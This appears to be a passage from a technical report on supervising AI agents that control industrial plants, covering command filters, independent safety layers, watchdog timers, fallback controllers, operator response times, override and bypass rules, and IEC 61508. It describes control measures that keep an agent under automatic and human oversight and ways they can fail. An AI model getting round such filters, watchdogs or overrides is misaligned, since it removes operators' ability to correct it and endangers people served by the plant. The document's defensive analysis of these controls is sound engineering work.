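The filters can be very fast. Rafy's filter took less than half a millisecond in 95 per cent of cases on a small grid. For the decision module of a mobile robot, Jäger and colleagues measured an average of 0.028 milliseconds and a worst case of 4.13 milliseconds, which is less than a tenth of the time between the robot's control steps. Larger models take longer, and the running time of filters that search for the best permitted command is harder to predict, because the search may occasionally run late or find no answer.

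A slow agent is usually a bigger problem than a slow filter. If a language model takes three minutes to answer, its command is based on readings that are three minutes old, so the filter should check the command against current readings. Each rejected command adds to the delay because the agent has to try again. Vyas and Mercangöz allowed up to four proposals per decision but paused the simulation while the agent worked, so their results don't include the effect of delay.

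The designer also has to decide what happens if the agents run out of time. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), a group of language-model agents proposes responses to faults, and a checker rejects any response that would break the plant's limits or move equipment too fast. If the agents find no safe plan within the time limit, control passes to the safety system. For the small tank with both faults, the limit would have to be well under three minutes.

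### Layers that fail together

Several layers are much safer than one only if the same fault does not disable them all. For the small tank, the engineer can list what each layer depends on:

| Layer | Runs on | Level reading | Stops the water with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits and interlocks | PLC | Ordinary sensor | Control valve |
| Command filter | Separate computer | Ordinary sensor | Control valve |
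| High-level trip | Its own relay | Float switch | Second valve |

A stuck level sensor can defeat the filter and any interlock that relies on its reading, and a jammed control valve defeats everything except the trip. The trip uses neither part, but a frozen pipe, a flooded cabinet or a technician who makes the same mistake on both level devices could still disable it along with other layers. Engineers have to look for shared causes like these one by one, because a list of components doesn't show them.

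Software layers need the same scrutiny. Sha requires that faults in the untrusted software neither corrupt nor delay the trusted part. If both run on one computer, a crash may stop both. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. *S3A* (2012) describes a later version that moves the fallback controller and the decision module to a separate chip. Nuclear regulators go further, and *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* cites Canadian rules requiring complete separation of safety and control systems.

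Using a second language model to check the first is a doubtful safeguard, because the two may share weaknesses. In the trial by Vyas and Mercangöz, the same model proposed the action and then checked it in a second call.

Separation also has to withstand deliberate attacks. In 2017, the Triton attack targeted a safety instrumented system. An agent that can write to the safety system, or that holds a password for it, gives an intruder another way in, and it could also switch off the trip by mistake. The tank's agent needs to know whether the trip has acted, but a one-way signal from the safety system is enough for that.

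## What should happen when the agent fails or is switched off?

Something else has to run the process if a filter takes control away from the agent, the agent crashes, its network connection drops, or an operator stops trusting it and switches it off. Engineers faced a simpler version of this problem long before AI, when they had to decide what each valve should do if its power failed, and they built much of the solution into the equipment.

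### Springs, circuits and timers

In many industrial valves, compressed air pushes against a spring. If the air supply fails, the spring moves the valve to a position the designer chose. The chapter *Valve Actuators* in the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Fundamentals Handbook Mechanical Science* (1993) calls such a valve fail-open or fail-closed, depending on where the spring leaves it. The right position depends on what flows through the pipe. According to Forbes Marshall's *Control Valve Fail-Safe Modes Explained*, a valve for cooling water should fail open if the water cools a reaction that gives off heat, and a valve that feeds fuel to a burner should fail closed.

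Electric valves typically stay where they are when the power fails, according to the textbook page *Valve Failure Modes*. They need a battery or a spring to move to a safe position. Even a spring can't move a valve that rust or dirt has jammed. A safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers shows a valve that stayed closed because the linkage to its positioner had failed.

A trip circuit can work on the same principle as the spring. In the tank's high-level trip, a constant current through the float switch could hold the supply valve open. When the water lifts the float, the current stops and the valve closes. A cut wire also closes the valve, so staff find out about it at once. If the valve needed a current to close, a cut wire would disable the trip, and nobody would know until the next proof test. However, the safer design interrupts the water supply whenever a connection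 comes loose.

None of this equipment reacts to a crashed agent, because the air and the power are still on. A watchdog timer can detect the crash. The agent's software has to reset the timer at regular intervals, and if the timer runs out, a simple program in the PLC disconnects the agent. It has to run out early enough for the fallback to work:

longest timeout = time until the limit − time the fallback needs to take effect

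Suppose the agent on the smaller tank crashes with the inlet valve fully open and the water at 3 metres, rising by 1 centimetre a second. The water would reach the 4-metre limit in 100 seconds, and closing the valve takes 30 seconds to have an effect. The timeout can therefore be 70 seconds at most.

A timeout that is too short disconnects a healthy agent. Suppose the agent sends a signal every 10 seconds and the network loses 1 per cent of the signals at random. If the PLC disconnected the agent after one missing signal, it would do so about every 17 minutes. If it waited for three missing signals in a row, it would disconnect a healthy agent about every four months and still react to a real crash within about half a minute. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, which would make these false disconnections more frequent.

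Ideally, only a new command calculated from current readings can reset the watchdog timer, because a background program could keep resetting it while the model hangs. Even then, the watchdog detects only missing commands, so an agent that sends the wrong pump speed on time every ten seconds will never trigger it.

The cooling agent of Luo and colleagues had wider protection. The building returned to its ordinary program automatically if the agent produced no action or broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount. The developers and Trane could also disconnect the agent by hand, and Trane then had to flip a switch before the agent could resume control. Requiring a person to reconnect the agent makes sense after automatic disconnections too, because control could otherwise pass back and forth every few minutes.

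### What takes over

Once the agent is disconnected, the plant has five main options:

| Response | Suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last command | Short gaps and slow processes | Conditions change but the command does not |
| Return to a fixed setpoint | Plants whose ordinary control loops are still running | The setpoint may be wrong for the season or the load |
| Hand over to a fallback controller | Processes that need constant adjustment | The controller may be out of date |
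| Go to manual | Slow processes with trained staff on site | Nobody may be ready |
| Shut down | Processes that are harmless when stopped | The service stops, and stopping may itself be dangerous |

Holding the last command can be the best choice if both extremes are dangerous. Fabrico's *Control Valve Fail-Safe Position* gives the example of a valve that feeds water to a boiler, which could run dry if the valve closed and flood if it opened fully. But the held position is right only while demand for steam stays about the same. Similarly, if a crash leaves the larger tank's pump delivering 50 cubic metres an hour and the town's demand rises to 70, the level falls by a metre an hour.

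If an agent only chooses setpoints, the PLC's loop keeps running when the agent stops, so a plant can combine two of the responses. The PLC could hold the agent's last setpoint for 15 minutes, in case the connection comes back, and then move gradually to 3 metres. The 3-metre setpoint is better for a long outage because it does not depend on what the agent was planning when it crashed. If the last setpoint was 2 metres, for example, the agent may have been about to refill the tank before the morning.

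Some processes need a controller that keeps responding. A building's cooling load changes with the weather and the number of people inside, so Luo and colleagues kept the complete rule-based program as the default and treated the agent as an optional addition. Switching to manual control can also work if operators still have the skill and time.

With a language-model agent, the plant also has to decide when to give up on it. In the design of Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, a checker returns each rejected proposal to the model with the reason, and the model tries again. When a fixed budget of attempts runs out, control passes to an engineered fallback. The budget has to satisfy

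attempts × time per attempt + time the fallback needs < process safety time

where the process safety time is the time between a fault and the harmful event if nothing is done. With its outlet jammed and its level sensor stuck, the smaller tank overflows in about 170 seconds. If each attempt takes 25 seconds and the fallback needs 30, four attempts use up 130 seconds and six use up 180, which is too many. Vyas and colleagues suggest counting repeated failures of the same kind instead of all attempts, since a model that has made the same mistake three times will probably make it again.

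### Handing over without a jump

A sudden change of controller can jolt the equipment. Suppose the agent is running the pump at 75 per cent with the water at 2.8 metres, and the fallback follows the rule

pump speed = base + 50 × (3 − level)

with a base of 50 per cent. The fallback's first command would be 60 per cent, a drop of 15 points in an instant. In a long pipe, abrupt changes of flow can cause damaging pressure waves.

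Engineers avoid the jump with a bumpless transfer, in which the fallback calculates its base at the moment of handover. A base of 65 makes its first command 75 per cent, the same as the agent's last one. The fallback can then lower the base by one point a minute until it reaches 50.

It matters even more for controllers that adjust their own base, as many do. Suppose the fallback adds 5 points a minute to its base for every metre of shortfall, and keeps calculating while the agent is in charge. If the agent deliberately holds the water at 2.6 metres to save electricity, the fallback calculates a shortfall of 0.4 metres from its 3-metre target and adds 2 points a minute, or 120 points after an hour. On taking over, it would run the pump at full speed until some time after the water had passed 3 metres. The remedy is to make the fallback copy the agent's actual commands while it waits and continuously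 recalculate its base from them.

A plant needs a gradual handover for routine use and an abrupt one for emergencies. Gamble and Gao list a smooth transfer among the safety mechanisms of Google's cooling agent. If the agent has driven the water close to the limit, however, a fallback that starts from the agent's pump speed and moves away from it by one point a minute will be too slow.

The fallback also inherits the plant's current state, and even after a smooth handover it may not be able to handle that state. Xu and Tran (2026) show this with a pendulum on a cart in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*. One learned controller swings the pendulum up, and another balances it. The balancing controller can succeed only if the pendulum is close enough to upright at the handover, and the swing-up controller got it there in all their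 experiments. After a hard push, the swing-up controller can take over again and bring the pendulum back.

Buildings have constraints of this kind that act over longer periods. In Luo and colleagues' trials, a chiller was not supposed to switch on and off more than once in two hours. If the agent has just started a chiller that the fallback would not have used, the fallback has to keep it running for a while or break the rule.

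### When stopping makes things worse

Vyas and colleagues provide two simulated processes that respond differently to a stop. One is a mixing unit in which three tanks fill in turn and then empty into a fourth. If the agent fails, the plant can stop the pumps and close the valves, and the liquid stays where it is. Unless the ingredients spoil or react, the owner loses only time. The other is a reactor whose contents give off heat. Cutting all power could stop the cooling while the reaction continues, so a safe shutdown has to stop the feed and keep the cooling water flowing.

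Stopping an electricity grid harms the people who depend on it, and its equipment can't always disconnect safely. The blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 affected more than 50 million people, some for as long as 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from the European network of grid operators, attributes the collapse, which AI did not cause, to several weaknesses in conventional equipment and rules, mostly in voltage control.

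Grid voltage depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to the power they produced. A plant that absorbed 20 units while producing 100 megawatts would absorb 10 at 50 megawatts, and none once it disconnected. So the voltage rose whenever these plants produced less.

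At 12:32 the voltage was already rising, and large renewable plants had begun to cut their output by about 500 megawatts. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, and the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 more in several regions over the next two seconds. Each loss reduced the grid's absorption of reactive power, which pushed up the voltage at the plants still connected. By 12:33:24 Spain and Portugal had lost every link to the rest of Europe, and their grids collapsed.

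Disconnecting was a safe state for each power plant because it protected the plant's own equipment from high voltage, but it made the problem worse for the grid. Some plants also disconnected too readily. According to Power Magazine, their protection was set below the required voltage or acted instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. The rules left little room for error because they allowed the main Spanish grid to reach 435 kilovolts and required some generators to stay connected only up to that same voltage.

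The grid's last line of defence, which disconnects customers when the grid's frequency falls, worked as designed but didn't help. Falling frequency is the usual sign of too little generation. This collapse began with too much voltage, and disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage further because it lightens the load on the lines. Spain also had shunt reactors, which could have absorbed more reactive power, but operators had to connect them by hand. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of their capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest.

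AI agents could produce the same pattern if many of them share a fallback. Suppose the agents at the 2,000 waterworks, which each run a 100-kilowatt pump, all depend on one cloud service. If the service goes down, every watchdog timer expires within the same minute. If the fallback is to stop the pump, the grid loses up to 200 megawatts of demand at once. Stopping may be safe for each tank, but holding the last command and then changing over at a random time would be much better for the grid.

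### Planning for new kinds of failure

CISA and its partners ask owners to set their own thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when an agent's outputs no longer meet performance or safety standards. They also ask for failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. For the tank, the PLC might take over after three missing signals, after two rejected commands in ten minutes, or when the level leaves the range of 2 to 4 metres. A performance threshold can cover a longer period, such as a month in which the agent uses more electricity than the PLC would have.

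The guidance also says that adding an AI system to a plant creates new ways for the plant to fail. It asks owners to include these failures in their safety and incident procedures, together with ways to bypass or replace the AI system. The easiest failure to recognise is an agent that stops communicating. An agent may also act on hour-old readings, or have contradictory limits that leave it no permitted action. A disconnected agent may start sending commands again when its connection recovers, while the fallback is running the pump. The PLC should therefore accept commands from only one source at a time.

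Operators must be able to bypass the agent during an internet outage, which they can't do if the only way to switch it off is through the supplier's website. CISA and its partners advise owners to ask suppliers whether their products can work without a continuous connection, and to specify in the contract when the operator can disable AI features. Relying on a connection is riskiest for agents meant to protect the plant from faults, because a storm that floods a pump may also cut the agent's connection to the cloud.

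Operators may not be able to replace a faulty agent with its previous version, because the supplier may have withdrawn it. Vyas and colleagues note that cloud models can change without notice even when they have version numbers. If the new model does badly on a replay of stored faults and the old one is gone, the plant has to run on its fallback until the operator finds another model. The fallback therefore needs to be able to hold the process for longer than an hour.

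### A fallback that nobody uses

A fallback controller can become unsafe although nobody has changed it. Suppose the tank's pump delivers at most 60 cubic metres an hour, and the water has to stay above 1 metre. When the agent was installed, the town drew 65 cubic metres an hour for three hours every evening. The fallback, which holds the water at 3 metres, could cope easily:

3 − 3 × (65 − 60) / 20 = 2.25 metres

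Some years later the town has grown, and the evening demand is 75. The agent has learned to fill the tank to 3.5 metres beforehand, so the level drops to 1.25 metres and nobody notices a problem. If the fallback has to take over one afternoon, the level falls to

3 − 3 × (75 − 60) / 20 = 0.75 metres

which is below the minimum. The agent's success has allowed the owner to put off buying a bigger pump, and the plant now depends on the agent.

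Agents can also hide faults that the fallback will have to handle. In one of Luo and colleagues' buildings, the sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main pipe, where the water was not supposed to exceed 45 °F. The agent learned to compensate by setting the chiller to 47 °F. A fallback that set it to 45 °F would have produced water at 43 °F, which is safe but wasteful. If the error had been in the other direction, the same fallback would have produced water at 47 °F, above the limit. Luo and colleagues also found that chillers lose capacity over months and years as dirt and minerals build up, and regain it suddenly after cleaning, so rules tuned one year may be wrong the next.

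The fallback was used regularly in those trials, because the agent and the ordinary program alternated daily. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the trials as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout, so they can't show what happens to a fallback after five years without use.

The recovery from the Iberian blackout shows that backup arrangements can fail. Grid operators tried to restart several Spanish regions from local power stations. Power Magazine reports that attempts failed in Galicia, Andalusia and elsewhere, and operators had to restore power from neighbouring areas. Some of the stations meant for such restarts were hard to start, and some voice communications failed. The expert panel recommends realistic restart tests at least every three years.

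A plant can test its fallback much more often by handing over to it on purpose. If an agent saves 13 per cent of the energy, running the fallback for one day in 30 gives up only about 0.4 percentage points of that saving. The timing matters, though, because a handover on a quiet night would show that the fallback starts and the transfer is smooth, but would not reveal the evening shortage. The owner could first calculate how the fallback would cope with an evening peak, then run it through one with an operator present and the agent ready to fill the tank in time if the calculation looks bad.

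Some tests should start by disconnecting a network cable instead of using the off switch, because the off switch doesn't test whether the watchdog detects a loss of contact with the agent. Tests should also cover returning control to the agent. A language-model agent may come back with a history that ends a day earlier, so it should not get control until it has current readings and a record of what the fallback did.

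Operators can learn how well the fallback works from unplanned handovers, without running extra tests. The panel wants grid operators to investigate every unexpected disconnection of a generator, even on an ordinary day, so that they find wrong settings before the next emergency. Each time its agent drops out, a waterworks can similarly check how long the PLC took to respond, how far the pump speed jumped and how low the water fell.

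## Can a human operator take over in time?

Manual control works as a fallback only if the operators can take over before the process reaches its limit. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, divide an operator's response into detecting the problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and acting. The equipment needs time to respond as well, so the operator succeeds only if

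detect + understand + decide + act + equipment delay < process safety time

Suppose the smaller tank, which has a limit of 4 metres, is steady at 3.8 metres, with 0.05 cubic metres a second flowing in and the same amount flowing out. If the outlet jams, the water uses up the last 0.2 metres in

0.2 × 10 / 0.05 = 40 seconds

Closing the inlet valve takes 30 seconds to have an effect. That leaves the operator ten seconds to hear an alarm, work out what has happened, choose a response and press a button. With the larger tank's stuck sensor, the same operator has four hours if the water starts at 2.5 metres.

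Detection alone can use up much of the time. If the water is already at 4.4 metres when that sensor sticks, the cumulative-sum monitor takes seven of the 12 available minutes to raise an alarm, so the operator has five left.

### How long a response takes

Akintoye and Harrow give 20 to 30 minutes as the recommended minimum for an operator's response to a safety alarm. The figure comes from the 2007 edition of an industry guide that is now in its fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). To find out whether a process allows that long, they start with a simple estimate:

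time available = (limit − alarm setting) / rate of change

They then check the estimate in a simulator, because the rate can change during an upset. They tried this on part of a chemical plant, using three faults: an overheating compressor, excess pressure in a distillation column, and a loss of liquid at the bottom of the column. In all three cases the time available was well below the recommended minimum, so an alarm could not count as a layer of protection. The pressure alarm was set at 0.9 bar and the column could withstand 5.3 bar, but even this margin left too little time for an operator to respond.

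Moving the alarm doesn't always help. In the smaller tank with its outlet jammed, the water rises 5 millimetres a second, so a 20-minute warning would need 6 metres of room above the alarm, but the walls are only 5 metres high.

Nuclear engineers have measured response times in more detail. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, give the times from a 1994 US standard, which draws on measurements of operators in reactor simulators. For a response that takes a single manipulation, such as closing one valve, they are:

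| Expected frequency of the event | Diagnosis | Action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 reactor-years | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Once in 10 to 100 reactor-years | 10 minutes | 4 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Less than once in 100 reactor-years | 20 minutes | 6 minutes | 26 minutes |

Each further manipulation adds a minute. Diagnosis takes up most of the total in every row and takes four times as long for the rarest events as for the most common. A fault in an AI agent is likely to be unfamiliar, so the last row is the most sensible starting point.

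The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) has replaced the 1994 edition, so the current criteria may differ. Some practice is more cautious. Korean safety analyses assumed that operators do nothing for the first 30 minutes, which Lee and colleagues consider excessive for common events. Similarly, Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), says in *Early initiation of safety systems* that a plant's safety systems should keep it within safe limits for about 30 minutes without relying on operators to start, moderate or disable them.

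### How much risk an operator removes

Even with enough time, people sometimes fail to respond correctly. HSE's *Control systems* assumes a typical failure probability of 0.1 per demand for an operator in a well-designed system. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, this may fall to 0.01 at best. An ordinary operator response therefore reduces risk by a factor of ten, the smallest reduction in the SIL 1 band.

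Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, if an owner claims that an alarm reduces risk by more than a factor of ten, the alarm counts as a safety instrumented system, with the operator as one of its parts. A former HSE inspector goes further in Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* and says that preventing major accidents must not depend on a human response to an alarm.

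The factor of ten also assumes that whatever caused the problem has not disabled the alarm. According to slides by HSE (2016), an operator is not an independent layer of protection if they rely on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm, use a valve that belongs to another layer, or have other work to do at the time.

Suppose the agent lets the water get too high once a year, and in a quarter of these cases the cause is a stuck level sensor that also feeds the alarm. The alarm then never sounds. The chance that the operator fails to stop the water is

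0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325

so the operator reduces the number of demands on the high-level trip by a factor of three instead of ten. Better training would hardly change this, whereas an alarm with its own level sensor would.

A shared sensor contributed to the explosion at Britain's Buncefield oil depot in 2005. Akintoye and Harrow describe how a failed level sensor kept the high-level alarm from reaching the operator while a tank was filling. An independent switch should then have cut off the flow, but it failed too, and the tank overflowed.

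### An alarm every two and a half seconds

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disrupted the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and an explosion followed hours later. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds.

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists several causes besides the number of alarms. A control valve was shut although the control system showed it as open. The screens did not give an overview of the process. Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The trouble had been developing for hours, so a long process safety time is not enough if operators cannot work out what is wrong.

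Alarm management means keeping alarms few enough and useful enough for people to act on. HSE recommends ranking alarms by urgency, grouping those with a common cause and suppressing those that add nothing. Events that do not need the operator's attention belong in a log. A safety alarm should look different from the others, stay on the screen while it is active, and have a simple written response that the operator has practised.

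Alarms about an AI agent often lack a defined response. Human Factors 101 argues that a signal without one should not be an alarm, so plant staff have to decide beforehand what the operator should do, for example disconnect the agent and let the PLC hold the water at 3 metres. They also have to prevent too many messages from appearing when an agent drops out, because the watchdog timer, the command filter and several control loops may all report the same event.

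An agent could help by summarising the alarms. But CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely too much on AI can miss critical safety information that the AI misses. Safety alarms should therefore reach the operator directly, even if an agent sorts the rest.

### Three Mile Island

Operators can also respond quickly and do the wrong thing. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. A light in the control room showed only whether the valve was receiving a signal to open. When the light went out, the operators thought the valve had closed.

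Emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident and began to replace the lost water. But the water level in the pressuriser, a vessel connected to the cooling system, was rising, so the operators concluded that the system held too much water. Within a few minutes they sharply reduced the emergency flow. The level was misleading because steam was forming elsewhere in the system. Much of the core later melted.

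The operators had gone through all four steps in minutes, but their diagnosis was wrong. Regulators already knew that they were relying heavily on people. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Item B-17* recounts that in 1978 the agency was considering how much time operators need, and when a plant should start its protection automatically instead. Some reactor designs then could not cope with certain disturbances without operator action.

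An operator could make the same kind of mistake with an AI agent. Suppose the larger tank's level sensor sticks at 2.5 metres, but the agent works out from the flow meters that the tank is filling and stops the pump. The operator sees a level below the setpoint and a stopped pump, concludes that the agent has failed, and restarts the pump by hand. The agent's explanation might prevent this, but only if the operator has reason to trust it more than the level reading. A second level sensor would give the operator a faster way to check that reading.

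### What automation leaves for people to do

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a process can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, mostly watching for malfunctions and taking over when one occurs.

Taking over requires more skill than normal operation, because something is probably wrong with the process. But an operator who only watches gets less practice. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing around the target. Someone who has watched an automatic system for years may have become inexperienced again. If a water level starts to swing after they take over, they can't easily tell whether the equipment is faulty or their own adjustments are badly timed.

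The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over immediately from an agent starts without this knowledge.

Research on vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Automatic alarms therefore have to monitor the system, and somebody has to notice if the alarms stop working. Making operators write down the readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

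A good controller can also hide a fault, as the cooling agent did by compensating for a chiller's faulty sensor. Suppose the pump gradually wears out and the agent compensates by running it faster, at 60 per cent, then 75, then 90. The level stays at 3 metres and starts to fall only once the pump is at full speed, so the operator takes over a plant with no spare pumping capacity. Bainbridge's remedy is for the automatic system to monitor its own commands, as well as the process, for unusual changes.

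She also doubted that people could check a computer's decisions as it makes them. If the computer is used because it can consider more factors than a person, and do so faster, the person can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable. An operator could not repeat the cooling agent's comparison of thousands of settings, but could still notice that the water temperature it chose was odd for the season.

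Much of Bainbridge's paper is argument, and the studies it cites are from 1950 to 1981. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the problems remained.

Some recent evidence on loss of skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to point out growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. This is a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the drop.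 These doctors still did some examinations without AI, whereas a plant operator may not take over from an agent for a year.

### Keeping operators in practice

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Half an hour in a 12-hour shift is about 4 per cent of the time, so this loses only about 4 per cent of whatever the agent saves.

Where manual control would be too risky, operators need to practise on a simulator. A primitive one can teach the basic behaviour of the process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can teach the response to a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends training people in general problem-solving strategies. She also points out that the best automatic systems may require the most spending on training, because they give operators the least practice.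 An agent therefore probably won't save its owner money on training.

CISA and its partners recommend teaching staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, including vibration, voltage and their own senses. For the tank, that could mean walking over to look at the water. This advice is useful for a fault that takes hours to develop, but not for one that takes 40 seconds.

Some remedies can backfire. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend Bainbridge's argument to the standard measures for preventing human error, including training, procedures and better design. For example, a manual with a procedure for every possible agent failure might take longer to search than the failure takes to cause damage. Bainbridge had also pointed out that procedures can't cover everything, so plants train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to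 think for themselves when no instruction applies.

### Approval, veto and override

A person can oversee an agent in several ways, which differ most in what happens if that person does nothing:

| Arrangement | If the operator does nothing | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The command never reaches the plant | Infrequent changes that can wait | Urgent actions come too late |
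| Veto within a set time | The command goes ahead | Routine changes with slow effects | Silence may mean that nobody looked |
| Override after an alarm | The agent stays in control | Slow processes with good alarms | The harm may already have begun |

Approval is the safest of these against a harmful command, provided the operator really checks the command. If an agent proposes an action every minute and each check takes 30 seconds, checking takes up six hours of a 12-hour shift. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

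Operators under this kind of pressure may start approving proposals without reading them. If they check one proposal in five and recognise 90 per cent of the harmful ones they check, they stop only 18 per cent of all harmful proposals. A veto would stop the same share, so approval loses its main advantage once operators click automatically. Approval still protects the plant when the operator is away from the desk, because the agent cannot act without it.

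A veto needs a waiting period long enough for someone to notice the proposal, understand it and object. Ten minutes might be reasonable for lowering the larger tank's setpoint by 20 centimetres. It would be too long for the smaller tank's inlet valve, because the water can rise from 3.8 metres to an overflow in four minutes.

An agent's actions do not all need the same oversight arrangement. The smaller tank's agent could close the inlet valve on its own but need approval to open it beyond a certain point. This works if one direction is clearly safer. The safer direction is less clear for the larger tank, where stopping the pump can leave the town without water.

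CISA and its partners advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, citing safety and latency. They say human oversight also keeps operators in practice for emergencies, but warn that problems can escalate before operators notice.

The advice and the warning are compatible if the person approves actions in advance, because a bad command can't start an escalation until someone lets it through. They conflict if the person only supervises, because supervision would then fail in exactly the way the warning describes. Even with advance approval, a fault in the plant keeps developing while the agent waits for permission. Adding a person to a decision that has to take effect within 40 seconds also makes the latency problem worse.

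For AI that changes control logic, the guidance suggests using safety thresholds, alternative sensors or changes of state to create points at which a person steps in. For instance, the larger tank's agent might move the setpoint freely between 2.5 and 3.2 metres and need approval beyond that. While the agent waits for approval, the PLC holds the water at 3.2 metres, so a slow reply does no harm. This is only a partial answer, because it requires a plant that can safely hold its current state until the person responds.

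Bainbridge's conclusion still seems right for faster processes. She wrote that operators can shut a process down manually if it can be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening, but that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

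### Who may switch off what

Any operator on shift should be able to override the agent at any time, without first proving it wrong. A mistaken override usually only reduces the plant's efficiency, because the fallback takes over and the high-level trip still works. The operator can record the reason afterwards.

If overrides are easy, operators may use them often. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Operators may override an agent frequently because they distrust it, because they want to keep their skills, or because it performs badly, so the owner should ask them why before making the switch harder to reach.

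Interlocks still limit what an operator can do after overriding the agent. HSE also wants control systems to block operator commands that might trigger the protection system, or at least to verify them.

Bypassing a safety function is much more serious, because it removes the protection against the operator's mistakes as well as the agent's. A bypass is sometimes justified, such as when testing a sensor or starting up a process whose normal readings during startup would cause a trip. HSE expects a plant to have procedures for authorising, securing, recording, monitoring and reviewing these bypasses, and for resetting the protection. It also says trips should not reset themselves without adequate justification.

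These controls are strict because a forgotten bypass changes nothing in normal operation. Suppose the larger tank's trip has a PFD of 0.002, and each year somebody leaves it in bypass for a week. The average over the year is

(358 × 0.002 + 7 × 1) / 365 ≈ 0.021

which is ten times as high and lowers the trip from SIL 2 to SIL 1. The equipment is as good as before, and the operator's screen may look the same every day.

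A bypass should require approval from someone other than the person requesting it, since the pressure to keep a plant running is strongest when something is already going wrong. The agent should be unable to apply or approve a bypass. The owner let the agent run the pump on the assumption that the trip would catch its worst mistakes, so while the trip is bypassed, the operators should disconnect the agent or restrict it to a much narrower range.

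## How much control do standards and regulators allow an AI agent?

Few of the rules for industrial plants mention AI agents, and the main standards set much stricter requirements for the protection around a controller than for the controller itself. An owner who lets an agent run the tank's pump therefore faces fewer requirements than one who lets it operate the high-level trip. Most of these standards are voluntary until a law, regulator or contract makes them compulsory.

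### What IEC 61508 requires of safety software

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, treats software differently from hardware. Engineers can measure the rate at which a relay wears out, but software faults are systematic, which means they are mistakes that stay in the program until somebody removes them. According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's next edition, engineers generally cannot quantify the probability of such failures, but they may still claim to have reached the target failure rate if they have met all the standard's requirements. A safety integrity level (SIL) claim for software therefore depends mostly on how people wrote and checked the software, since a statistical proof would take centuries of trouble-free running.

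The developers begin with a hazard analysis, write down what the safety function has to do, and trace each requirement through the design and the code to a test. For the larger tank's trip, one requirement might be that the logic cuts the pump's power within a second of the water reaching 4.5 metres. This takes a few lines of code, which another engineer can read. After a change, they work out which parts it affects, verify those parts again and repeat earlier tests.

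ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, assesses how well each technique in IEC 61508 suits AI. Most suit the ordinary software around a model, such as the libraries that do its arithmetic, but several do not suit the model itself.

A learned model has no written specification to trace, because its developers specify the behaviour they want only indirectly, through the training data they choose. If an owner trained a neural network to do the trip's job and included examples of a stuck sensor, nobody could find the part of the network that handles stuck sensors and test it separately. Examples added later for a jammed outlet might also change how the network responds to a stuck sensor.

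Test coverage requirements are also hard to apply meaningfully to neural networks. For the higher safety integrity levels, IEC 61508 recommends tests that execute every statement and branch of a program. Neural networks typically have no branching statements, so one test may run all the code while trying only one of billions of possible inputs.

The current edition, from 2010, lists AI fault correction and dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself while running, as techniques it does not recommend at SIL 2 or above. ISO and IEC report that both entries are under review. They give a robot that keeps adjusting its own network as an example of dynamic reconfiguration.

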